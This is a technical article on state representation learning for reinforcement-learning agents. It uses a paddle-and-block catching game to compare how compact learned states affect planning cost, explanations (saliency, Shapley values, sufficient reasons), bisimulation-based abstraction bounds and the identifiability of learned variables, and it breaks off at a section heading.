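# State representation learning for explaining and planning what agents do

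## States, features and explanations of an agent's choices

State representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns an agent's observations into short descriptions of its situation. An agent is a program that makes decisions, and an observation is the raw input it receives at one moment, such as a camera image. An observation can hold thousands of numbers even when only a handful of facts bear on the next move. For example, a robot pushing a cup needs the cup's position, but its camera also records the grain of the table. Engineers used to pick out the relevant facts by hand. A learned description could reduce the computation needed for planning, because there are fewer situations to plan over. It could also make the agent's choices easier to explain, because there is less to describe, but this assumes that people can tell what the learned numbers mean, which planning does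 not require.

### A game that three numbers describe

François-Lavet and Precup (2018), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, tested an agent on a small video game in which it slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling block. The agent receives an image of 36 by 36 pixels, or 1,296 numbers, but three quantities determine all of them: the paddle's column, the block's column and the block's row.

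Researchers usually model such a game as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A state describes the situation in enough detail for the agent to choose an action, and a feature is one variable in that description. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next.

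For example, in a simplified version of the game, the columns are numbered from the left and the rows from the top, 1 to 36. At each step, the block falls one row, and the paddle, on row 36, moves one column left, moves one column right or stays still. The round ends when the block reaches row 36. The agent earns one point if the paddle is in the same column as the block and loses one if it is not. If the paddle is in column 20 and the block is in column 12, row 28, the state is (20, 12, 28).

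A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy by trial and reward. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state by following its policy. An action value is the same total with the first action fixed in advance. In state (20, 12, 28), the paddle has eight columns to cover and eight steps to do it in. With a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect play afterwards, moving left has a value of $0.9^7$, about 0.48, because the agent scores the point on the eighth move. Moving right and staying put each have a value of about −0.48, because the paddle would have seven steps left and need nine after moving right or eight after staying put.

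The agent receives pixels, though, not (20, 12, 28), so it needs an encoder. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the encoder as a function $\phi$ that maps observations $o$ to a learned state $x$, a short list of numbers. The policy then uses $x$ instead of the pixels.

Whether one image is enough depends on the game. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022) distinguish problems in which a single observation determines the state, so that $x_t = \phi(o_t)$, from problems in which the encoder also needs earlier observations, so that $x_t = \phi(o_t, \dots, o_{t-n})$. One image of the simplified game is enough because the block only falls. If the block could also drift sideways, a still image would not show the direction, and the encoder would need at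 least two images. Echchahed and Castro note that agents that play Atari games often receive their last few frames stacked together for this reason.

Three quantities with 36 values each give at most 46,656 states. There are $2^{1296}$ possible images of 36 by 36 pixels, even if every pixel is either black or white, which is roughly 1 followed by 390 zeros. Only 46,656 of those images can occur in the simplified game, but an agent that starts from pixels has no list of them.

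### One move, explained twice

Someone who sees the paddle move left may want to know why it did so, why it did not move right instead, or what the agent does in general. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups methods by what they explain and how they explain it. The survey counts 90 works that explain a single action, 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions, and 176 that explain the whole policy.

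The first question, "why did you move left?", can be answered in pixels. The common tool is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. In one version, which Saulières describes, a program blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the agent's policy and value estimate change, and repeats this across the whole image. The map highlights the patches where blurring causes the largest changes. For an agent that plays the catching game well, one would expect it to highlight the block and the paddle, whether the paddle moved left or right. The map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not whether the block's column, its row or its distance from the paddle mattered.

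The three quantities are enough to explain why the agent moves left: the block is eight columns away in that direction and lands in eight steps. They also explain why it doesn't move right, which would leave it nine columns to cover in seven steps. A counterfactual is an altered case in which the agent would choose differently. Here, if the block were in column 28 instead of 12, a good agent would go right. Producing a counterfactual in pixels means generating a whole new image, which can go wrong in ways that three numbers cannot. For example, Saulières reproduces a counterfactual for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man that is meant to show a situation in which the agent would turn left, but Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing from the image.

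The gap is clearest when someone asks for the whole policy. Written in terms of the three quantities, the policy fits on one line: go left if the block's column is smaller than the paddle's, right if it is larger, and otherwise stay. It can't be written as briefly in terms of 1,296 pixel values. Researchers who want a policy in the form of a decision tree, a branching list of tests that ends in an action, have the same problem. Some of those in Saulières's survey therefore replace the image with a list of game objects and their coordinates before they build the tree.

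### What experts supply by hand

All of these answers depended on someone having named the three quantities. For years explanation methods relied on a person to name such quantities, and many still do.

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) use the example of an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right. It must avoid traps and a monster that moves towards it, and it receives a small penalty for walking through forest. The agent works with coordinates, markers for what lies in adjacent tiles, and numerical rewards. The method keeps these and adds two translations. The first turns each state into concepts that a designer has defined in advance, such as being next to a wall, next to a trap or in the forest. The second turns an action in such a situation into the probabilities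 of outcomes, also defined in advance, such as reaching the goal or ending up next to the monster. The designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The translators can be classifiers, small models trained to recognise each concept from the raw state.

The method then takes on "why not" questions. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The agent's own policy is the "fact" and the user's alternative is the "foil". To turn the foil into a policy that a program can run, van der Waa and colleagues add a bonus to the agent's action values:

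$$Q_{\text{foil}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{agent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{user}}(s,a)$$

The added term favours the actions in the user's question and fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent eventually returns to its usual behaviour. The method simulates both policies in a model of the environment for a set number of steps, and the two translations convert each path into concepts and outcomes. It then fills a sentence template with whatever appears on the agent's path but not on the foil's. In the catching game, the designer would supply "block to the left" as a concept and "catch" and "miss" as outcomes, and the reply to "why not right?" would mention the catch.

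Van der Waa and colleagues showed pairs of example explanations to 82 people in a pilot survey and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the policy to explanations of a single action, and they liked ample information. The researchers add that the grid was so simple that the best single action was mostly obvious. The survey measured which explanations people liked and did not test whether they could predict the agent afterwards.

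The translation is the weak spot of the design. The designer must think of the concepts and define them, so an explanation can never mention a consideration that the designer left out. The classifiers can also err, and the explanation then describes a situation the agent was not in.

Researchers still use hand-picked features. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explain agents in MicroRTS, a small strategy game whose full state on a 16 by 16 map is a block of 6,912 numbers. They replace this block with features that experts nominated, each a count of units of one type, such as the player's own ranged units or the enemy's barracks. They decided against features that a program discovers without supervision because people still have to do substantial work to group, prune and align such features before using them. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant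 Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how practitioners usually pick a set of concepts (one example is whether a paddle's location is greater than zero), train a policy on it, look at the results and pick again. Their algorithm automates the selection, but a person or a language model still has to write the list of candidates.

### Learning the state

State representation learning aims to do without the list. *State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) defines it as learning features that are few in number, change over time and respond to the agent's actions. The learner has no access to the true state, only to observations, actions and sometimes rewards, so training uses indirect objectives, such as predicting the next learned state. In the catching game, the encoder receives images and moves but no description of paddles or columns.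 A successful encoder produces a few numbers from which one could recover the three quantities.

Lesort and colleagues also claim that a low-dimensional state is easier for humans to interpret and use, and the hope of better explanations depends on this claim. They state it as a general rule: "the higher the dimension, the less interpretable the result is for humans". Their definition of interpretability is demanding, because it requires that a person be able to link a change in the representation to a change in the environment and know why the representation responded to it.

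This argument is reasonable, but Lesort and colleagues report no test of it on people in their survey. The evaluation methods they list measure how well an agent performs with the learned state, how well the state preserves distances and neighbourhoods, how cleanly it separates the underlying factors, and how accurately one can recover the true state from it. In the method closest to a human judgement, a researcher looks at images that lie close together in the learned space to see whether they belong together.

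Saulières repeats the claim eight years later and cites Lesort and colleagues for it. Few of the more than 250 papers in the same survey build explanations this way. Sixteen start from states that people cannot read and produce a readable substitute. Eight of these cluster states into groups, and the other eight, including François-Lavet and Precup's work, transform the state into something else, such as objects or a few learned numbers. At least five more papers compute groups of states in order to draw a graph of the policy, but Saulières lists them under interpretable policies. Including five more would bring the total to 21, still less than a tenth of the papers reviewed.

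Saulières collected papers only up to 2024. Later work includes *ReShap* (2026), which starts from compact features that a network learned from Atari images and calculates how much each one contributed to the agent's choice. It also includes a study of whether these calculations help users understand and trust the agent.

### Small, sufficient, disentangled, understood

Writers on learned states often move from "low-dimensional" to "interpretable" in a single sentence and overlook at least two other properties. The catching game is simple enough to distinguish all four. The five encodings below represent the same moment, with the paddle in column 20 and the block in column 12, row 28.

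| Encoding | Content at this moment | Enough to choose the move? | Enough to redraw the image? | One variable per feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 1,296 pixel values | yes | yes | no |
| Single code number | 25,047 | yes | yes | no |
| Side on which the block lies | "left" | yes | no | no |
| Sum of the two columns, their difference, block's row | 32, 8, 28 | yes | yes | no |
| Paddle's column, block's column, block's row | 20, 12, 28 | yes | yes | yes |

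To compute the code number, we subtract one from each of the three quantities, multiply the first result by 1,296 and the second by 36, and add all three. This single number uniquely identifies every state of the game. No learned state could have fewer features, but nobody could use the number without knowing the formula.

Lesort and colleagues call a state low-dimensional when it is significantly smaller than the observation, so a low-dimensional state can still be large. The states in the systems they review range from two numbers for the position of a mobile robot to 512 for a robot that pokes a cube, where the input is a 240 by 240 image with depth. A state of 512 features may greatly help a learning algorithm, but it is still a lot for a person to read. Some systems also use more numbers than the task requires, for example six for an arm with two joints.

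A learned state is sufficient for a given decision or prediction if it keeps all the information needed for it. A state can therefore be sufficient for choosing an action but not for explaining that choice. Echchahed and Castro explain that too much information slows an agent's learning, while too little rules out the best policy. By that standard, the single word "left" is an ideal state in the simplified game, because it always determines a best move. But it cannot support the earlier explanation that moving right would miss the block, which requires the distance and the number of steps remaining.

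In a disentangled state, each feature tracks one variable of the world. Only the last row of the table qualifies. Disentanglement plausibly helps readability, but neither guarantees the other. "Eight columns to the left" is the most natural description of the example, yet it is an entangled feature because it is a difference of two variables. An encoder might instead devote one number entirely to the paddle's column and let it run from 0.9 at the left edge to −0.4 at the right, in uneven steps and without a label. That feature is disentangled, but it means nothing to a reader until someone works out what it tracks.

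Here, a feature counts as interpretable when a person can state its meaning and use it to predict what the agent will do. Calculations on the encoder alone can't establish this, because it depends on people as well as on the feature. Echchahed and Castro rightly list disentanglement and interpretability as separate things to assess, but the procedures they give for interpretability disturb parts of the input or the learned state, or trace gradients, to see what the agent responds to. To measure whether people understand the features, researchers have to show them to people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 included a user study.

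## Theory: what a smaller state space saves and what it can lose

Each yes-or-no feature used to describe a situation doubles the number of possible states, so $n$ features give $2^n$ states. In SysAdmin, a standard test problem in planning, an agent looks after a ring of machines, each of which is either working or down. At every step, it reboots one machine or does nothing. Ten machines have 1,024 possible states, and twenty have 1,048,576.

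### The cost of planning

Value iteration is the textbook way to plan when the agent has a model of its environment. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves the guesses in repeated sweeps:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The model supplies the reward $R(s,a)$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In each sweep, the algorithm tries every action in every state and sums over every possible next state, which takes about $|S|^2|A|$ steps for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. One sweep takes 11.5 million steps for ten machines, which allow 11 actions, and 23 trillion for twenty machines, two million times as many.

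These figures assume that any state can follow any other. In the catching game, each action leads to exactly one next state, and a program that skips the impossible ones needs only $|S||A|$ steps. This is a large saving, but the number of steps still grows with $|S|$. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that a running time polynomial in the number of states is often still too long, because the number of states grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of objects a robot has to arrange.

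Merging states into groups reduces $|S|$. If someone could sort the states of the twenty machines into 1,000 groups, a sweep would take 21 million steps instead of 23 trillion.

### The cost of explaining

Explanations also get more expensive with every feature. One common method computes Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are the $n$ features of a state, and the payoff is the agent's move. The share of feature $i$ is

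$$\psi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the average move over all states that agree with the present one on the features in $C$. The formula measures how much the average changes when feature $i$ becomes known, for every possible set of features already known, and takes a weighted mean of the changes.

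In a smaller version of the catching game, the grid has ten columns and ten rows, and the paddle is on row 10. A move to the left counts as −1, staying as 0 and a move to the right as 1. In this example, the agent always moves towards the block, and all positions are equally likely. The paddle is in column 8 and the block in column 3, so the agent moves left. If no positions are known, the average move is 0. If only the paddle's column is known, two of the ten possible columns for the block are to the right and seven are to the left, so the average is −0.5. Knowing only the block's column also gives −0.5, and knowing both columns gives −1. Knowing the block's row doesn't change any of these averages. Each column therefore gets a share of −0.5 and the row gets 0, and the shares add up to the move.

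Three features have eight subsets, each with its own $v(C)$. Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ features generally requires $2^n$ of these values, which is 32 for five features and 1,048,576 for twenty. The network in *ReShap* turns a stack of four frames, containing 28,224 numbers, into 16 features. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, which a computer can handle, whereas the number of subsets of 28,224 pixel values has about 8,500 digits. Programs often estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets instead, and some models allow shortcuts. For decision trees, an exact calculation takes only polynomial time, according to *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024).

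Shapley values divide the credit among all the features, but a reader may want only the few that determine the decision. Amir and colleagues define two such explanations. A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. In the example, the two columns together are a sufficient reason for moving left. Neither is sufficient alone, because a paddle in column 8 would move right for a block in column 9. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the decision if they took other values. In the example, the block's column alone is a contrastive reason.

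A program can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous features in polynomial time for a decision tree, but the same task is NP-hard for a neural network, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Amir and colleagues treat this as mathematical support for the common belief that trees are easier to interpret, although the result is about computing time rather than how easily a person can understand the model.

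A sufficient reason has to hold for all values of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. An explanation of the catching game in pixels would therefore have to cover images with two blocks. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognises realistic inputs, and Amir and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason can then be NP-hard even if the policy is a simple tree. A well-chosen state avoids the problem, because every combination of two columns and a row is a possible moment in the game. With a learned state of sixteen numbers, there is no guarantee that every combination is possible. *ReShap* deals with this by weighting states according to how likely they are under the agent's policy.

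*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a minimal sufficient reason for a neural network's decision. The method starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if the decision could otherwise change. In one example, a small network with inputs 0, 1 and 1 predicts class 2. When the last two inputs are fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 2 stays between 46 and 55 and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22, so the last two inputs are sufficient.

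The procedure needs one such check per feature. With *ReShap*'s features that would be 16 checks instead of 28,224, and each would involve only the part of the network after the encoder. But each check is still NP-complete in the size of that part, and the explanation would use learned features that someone would still have to interpret.

Bassan and colleagues keep the original inputs but shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range that is guaranteed to contain the original output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original, though it may include features the original does not need. The method then restores neurons step by step and drops the unneeded features. Merging states does not guarantee that an explanation stays true, and its other guarantees depend on which states are grouped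 together.

### Which states can share a group

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns every state to a group, which the agent then treats as a single state. An encoder also groups observations when it gives them the same output. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the features inside a deep network as a state abstraction and the layers after them as a value estimator. To plan over the groups, a program needs a reward and transition probabilities for each group, which it obtains by averaging over the states in that group.

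The strictest useful rule is bisimulation. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Suppose the block in the small game is on row 9, with one move left. A paddle in column 4 with the block in column 5 is bisimilar to a paddle in column 6 with the block in column 7, because in both states moving right catches the block, the other two moves miss it, and the round ends. The two states are not bisimilar if the block is directly above the paddle, in column 5 in one state and in column 1 in the other. Moving left misses the block in column 5, but in column 1 the wall holds the paddle in place,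 so the same action catches it.

Researchers have also turned the rule into a distance, so that states can be nearly bisimilar. In the version that Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, use, the distance between two states is

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \big( |R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d(T(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s_2,a)) \big)$$

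The term $W_d$ measures how far probability must be moved, with distance measured by $d$ itself, to turn the first state's distribution over next states into the second's. Bisimilar states have distance zero. The optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance divided by $1-\gamma$.

An agent that only has to act well needs less information about the state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks five kinds of abstraction from the one that preserves the most information to the one that preserves the least. An abstraction that meets one condition in the table also meets all those below it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the results for planning and for Q-learning, which learns action values by trial and error without a model.

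| What the states in a group share | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities between groups (bisimulation) | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| All action values, under every policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| All action values under perfect play | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| The best action and its value | finds a best policy | values may not settle, but the top-rated action is a best one |
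| The best action only | can fail | can fail |

The failure in the last row can occur when a planner searches for the best policy using these groups. The planner uses only averages over each group, and the action that is best in every member state may not look best in the average. The groups can still store a known best policy without loss, because all states in a group share the same best action.

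Walsh and colleagues give an example with four variables: an agent's horizontal position, its vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The state must therefore include the colour to preserve the values of all actions under optimal play. The two coordinates are enough if only the best action and its value need to be preserved. The horizontal position alone determines the best action, but a planner that uses only this variable ends up with an inferior policy.

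### One block on a 10 by 10 grid

The catching game on the small grid has ten paddle columns, ten block columns and ten rows, which gives 1,000 states. The score is still +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, with a discount factor of 0.9.

The states can be grouped by just the row and the offset, which is the number of columns from the paddle to the block. The offset runs from −9 to 9, so there are 19 × 10 = 190 groups. The block is always inside the grid, so a paddle moving towards it never runs into a wall. A catch is therefore possible if and only if the offset, ignoring its sign, is no larger than the number of moves remaining. All states in a group have the same value under perfect play, and moving towards the block is a best action in all of them. This puts the 190-state version in the fourth row of the table. The walls keep it out of the third row, because with the block directly overhead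 and one move remaining, moving left has a value of −1 in column 5 but +1 in column 1, where the wall stops the paddle.

Such disagreements occur in 17 of the 190 groups, always when the paddle has exactly one move to spare and the action leads away from the block. They never affect good play, but they do affect the answer to "why didn't you go left?". In column 5 the paddle would have missed the block, while in column 1 moving left would have made no difference because the wall would have kept the paddle under it. An explainer given only the offset and the row can't determine which answer applies.

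The most drastic version keeps only the sign of the offset, which leaves three groups: left, overhead and right. These groups are enough to choose a best move but, as before, not to explain it. For example, the group "left" contains two states with the paddle in column 8 and the block in column 3, one with the block on row 2 and the other with it on row 8. In the first, the paddle has eight moves to cover five columns, and the state's value is about 0.48. In the second, it has two moves, so a miss is certain and the value is −0.9. The agent moves left in both states. It has a good reason to do so in the first, but in the second every move is equally bad. An abstract policy graph, which draws groups of states as boxes and the transitions between them as arrows, would not show this difference if it used these three groups.

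Another version groups two states together exactly when each of the three actions has the same value in both under perfect play, which is the third condition in the table. Each of rows 2 to 9 has six possible patterns of catch and miss across the three actions. Row 1 has five, because a catch is always possible from there, and all finished rounds form one group, for a total of 54 groups. This version has fewer than a third as many states as the 190-state version but meets a stricter condition, so the number of groups is a poor guide to what they preserve.

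| Version | States | Steps per sweep, $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ | Which move is best? | Is a catch still possible? | Would a given other move still allow a catch? | How far away is the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns and row | 1,000 | 3,000,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Offset and row | 190 | 108,300 | yes | yes | in all but 17 groups | yes |
| Values of all three actions | 54 | 8,748 | yes | yes | yes | only sometimes |
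| Sign of the offset | 3 | 27 | yes | no | no | only if overhead |

The 54-state version can show that staying put would have missed, but often not why, because it mixes states with different offsets. The 190-state version can show that the block was five columns away with five moves left. For most readers the offset and the row are probably the best compromise, though the theory of good play would not lead us to choose them. Whether an encoder trained on images would learn these two quantities rather than a mixture of them is a separate question, called identifiability.

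Shapley values lose detail in the same way. For the agent that always moves towards the block, the offset receives the whole −1 and the row receives 0. Calculating this requires four feature subsets instead of eight. With the sign as the only feature, there are two subsets and the sign receives everything. Each reduction shortens the calculation, but the last result shows only that the agent went left because the block was on the left.

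### When states are only nearly alike

Exact rules often merge very little. One of the test problems that Abel and colleagues used has 100 states with random transitions, and no two of its states have identical action values. They therefore let states share a group if, for every action, their values under perfect play differ by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then in any state $s$ the loss from planning on the groups satisfies

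$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value under perfect play and $V^{\pi_\phi}$ is the value of the policy that the planner found on the groups.

The constant comes from the way errors add up in the proof. Averaging within groups distorts the action values by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, which adds up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted future. The planner may underrate the best action and overrate another by that amount each, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the same constant, multiplied by the maximum reward when that is not 1.

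With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss is $200\varepsilon$. No policy can collect more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05, which is half a percent of the possible range of values. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2, a fifth of the maximum.

The catching game is an extreme example of how loose the bound can be. A catch scores 1 and a miss scores 0, to fit the assumption about rewards. In the 190-state version, the largest difference in action values within a group is 1, between moving left in column 5 and moving left in column 1 with the block overhead. The bound therefore allows a loss of 200, although the maximum score is 1 and the actual loss is zero. The bound is this loose because it includes every difference in action values, even for moves that the agent has no reason to make.

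Abel and colleagues' experiments show a similar gap. In Taxi, a driving task on a grid with passengers to collect and deliver, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value. They used a discount factor of 0.95, for which the bound is $800\varepsilon$ and the highest possible value is 20. The bound therefore allowed a loss of 16 to 20 at these tolerances, or 80% to 100% of the highest possible value. At larger tolerances, the reward fell sharply once the groups combined states that the taxi had to tell apart to reach its goal. The bound proves that the loss shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, but it gives a designer little help in choosing a tolerance.

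Grouping states by their values under perfect play requires knowing those values first. Abel and colleagues solved each problem before merging its states, so their experiments show how far one can compress a problem, but not that compression saved any work. Grouping states by their rewards and transitions requires no solution in advance, but the guarantee is much weaker. For a game with 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound in the 2016 paper is about 1.8 million times $\varepsilon$. Abel reports that other researchers later found a mistake in that proof and improved the bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which lowers it to about 180,000 times $\varepsilon$ in this example.

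Abel asks that an abstraction take little computation to find, make planning faster and preserve good behaviour. Any two of these are easy to achieve together. Leaving the states as they are takes no computation and preserves good behaviour, but doesn't make planning faster. Merging them all into one takes little computation and makes planning fast, but the resulting plan is useless. Solving the problem first and then grouping states by their best action gives a small abstraction that preserves good behaviour, but the planning has already been done. The three-state version of the catching game is of this last type.

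Finding the smallest possible abstraction can be NP-hard. Part of the difficulty comes from grouping states within a tolerance. State A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so there are many ways to draw the groups. Rounding action values to fixed steps removes this choice because states are then grouped only if their rounded values match. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues) presents a class of value-preserving abstractions whose best version can be computed efficiently.

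### Trading size against loss

If no single tolerance is right, an agent could start with coarse groups and refine them as it learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, works out when it should do so. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1950s, deals with how many bits a description needs if it may contain a given amount of error. In Rosas's version, the description is an abstract state together with an abstract action, and the error is a relative of the bisimulation distance. An encoder may assign a state to several groups with different probabilities. The program looks for the encoder that minimises

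$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta$$

The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state $\bar S$ retains about the true state $S$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the number of further bits that the abstract action $\bar A$ retains about the state and action. $\bar\Delta$ is the average error. A larger $\beta$ penalizes errors more and gives finer groups.

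To decide when to raise $\beta$, Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

$$\frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}$$

The learning error is how much the estimates would still change in another sweep over the current groups. The abstraction error reflects how different the merged states are, and further planning can't reduce it. For example, if both errors are 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 2. More planning on the same groups could lower it only to 1. The agent should therefore refine its groups once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. This bound concerns the accuracy of value estimates, while that of Abel and colleagues concerns the reward lost by acting, so their constants aren't directly comparable.

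Rosas tested the rule on three small problems and measured how much information about states and actions the agent retained when it first performed optimally. It kept the equivalent of 32% of the original state-action pairs in Four Rooms, a navigation task, 16% in Taxi, and 13% in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a door. Exact bisimulation of states reduced none of the three problems. A more flexible exact method, which can also match actions with different names, such as left in one state with right in its mirror image, reduced them to 95%, 33% and 20%. Rosas attributes the difference to errors that the adaptive method tolerates because they may not matter for the best policy, but these errors involve the same kind of detail that a "why not" question asks about.

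For SysAdmin, Rosas also examined whether the abstract states correspond to anything a person would recognise. In systems of two to seven machines, the abstract states carried an average of 0.97 bits of information about the number of failed machines and 0.82 bits about the longest run of neighbouring failures. They carried the most information, 1.2 bits, about patterns of failure among three adjacent machines. These results are encouraging, but Rosas chose the candidate features in advance, and the largest system has only 128 states. Probabilistic groups are also hard to explain because a state can belong partly to several of them. Rosas suggests switching to fixed groups when a person has to interpret the result.

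In this theory, loss means lost reward. The theorems limit how much worse the agent will do with merged states, but they don't measure which questions a reader can no longer get answered. The three-state catching game loses no reward, yet its states don't distinguish an easy catch from a certain miss. A small state can therefore be safe for acting and still omit the reason for the action. A designer who wants an agent to answer "why not right?" has to require at least the values of the rejected moves, even if the agent can play well without them. If the answer is to mention distances or walls, the agent also needs the features that describe them.

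## Theory: when learned variables match the variables of the world

An encoder for the catching game could learn one number each for the paddle's column, the block's column and the row, or it could learn three mixtures of these quantities. A planner can work with either, but someone who wants to know what each number means needs the unmixed version. Variables are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them up to a stated ambiguity, such as their order or sign. Accurate prediction alone does not guarantee this, but three theorems from 2026 give conditions under which an encoder recovers the variables, at least in part.

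### Two descriptions of one position

Let $p$ be the paddle's column and $b$ the block's column, and define two new numbers:

$$u = \frac{p+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ describe the same position on axes turned by 45 degrees. With the paddle in column 20 and the block in column 12, $u$ is about 22.6 and $v$ about −5.7. The new pair carries the same information, because $p = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. A program that predicts the next $p$ and $b$ can also predict the next $u$ and $v$ by converting to $p$ and $b$, predicting, and converting back. The squared error stays the same, because a rotation doesn't change distances. Other invertible mixtures can change the size of the error, but they also keep all the information.

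Neither $u$ nor $v$ is a single variable of the game. But $v$ is the offset divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so its sign alone decides the move, and the policy needs one feature instead of two. Like the offset, $v$ receives all of the Shapley credit for the move. The representation that gives the shortest explanation can therefore differ from the one that recovers the true variables.

The mixture is this convenient only because the angle is 45 degrees. At 20 degrees, the features are $0.94p + 0.34b$ and $-0.34p + 0.94b$, and the rule becomes "left if the second feature is less than 0.47 times the first". An objective that rewards only prediction does not favor either angle. Even $v$, like the offset, leaves out whether the paddle is against a wall. Someone who has the true columns can subtract them to get the offset, but someone with an unknown mixture must work out the mixture before they can get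 the columns or the offset. This is a good reason to recover the true variables first and build the short explanation from them.

### What unordered images leave open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled features without supervision is impossible unless both the models and the data satisfy further assumptions. Their theorem applies when the world has at least two independent, continuous variables and the learner sees only unlabeled, unordered observations. In every such world, infinitely many alternative sets of variables mix all the true ones but have the same distribution and can generate the same observations.

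We can construct such an alternative in the catching game. Suppose the two columns are independent and evenly distributed, and we measure them as fractions of the screen's width. Rotating them would turn the square of possible positions into a diamond, which a learner could detect. So we first stretch each fraction onto a Gaussian (bell-curve) scale, then rotate, then squeeze the results back to between 0 and 1. A paddle at 0.80 and a block at 0.30 become 0.84 and −0.52 on the Gaussian scale, 0.22 and −0.97 after a 45-degree rotation, and 0.59 and 0.17 after squeezing. Over all positions, the new numbers are just as independent and evenly distributed as the old ones, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud leaves it unchanged.

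Locatello and colleagues also compared existing methods in experiments. The methods achieved the properties that their objectives encouraged, but picking out the well-disentangled models seemed to require labels. More disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree with one another.

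An agent sees images in order and knows its own actions, so it can learn from more than the images alone. Moving left changes $p$ but not $b$, while it changes both $u$ and $v$. A method called Action-Controllable Factorization uses such differences. The 2026 theorems use the order of the observations, the variety of the actions and the pattern of pixels that each variable affects.

### Consecutive observations: recovery up to a rotation

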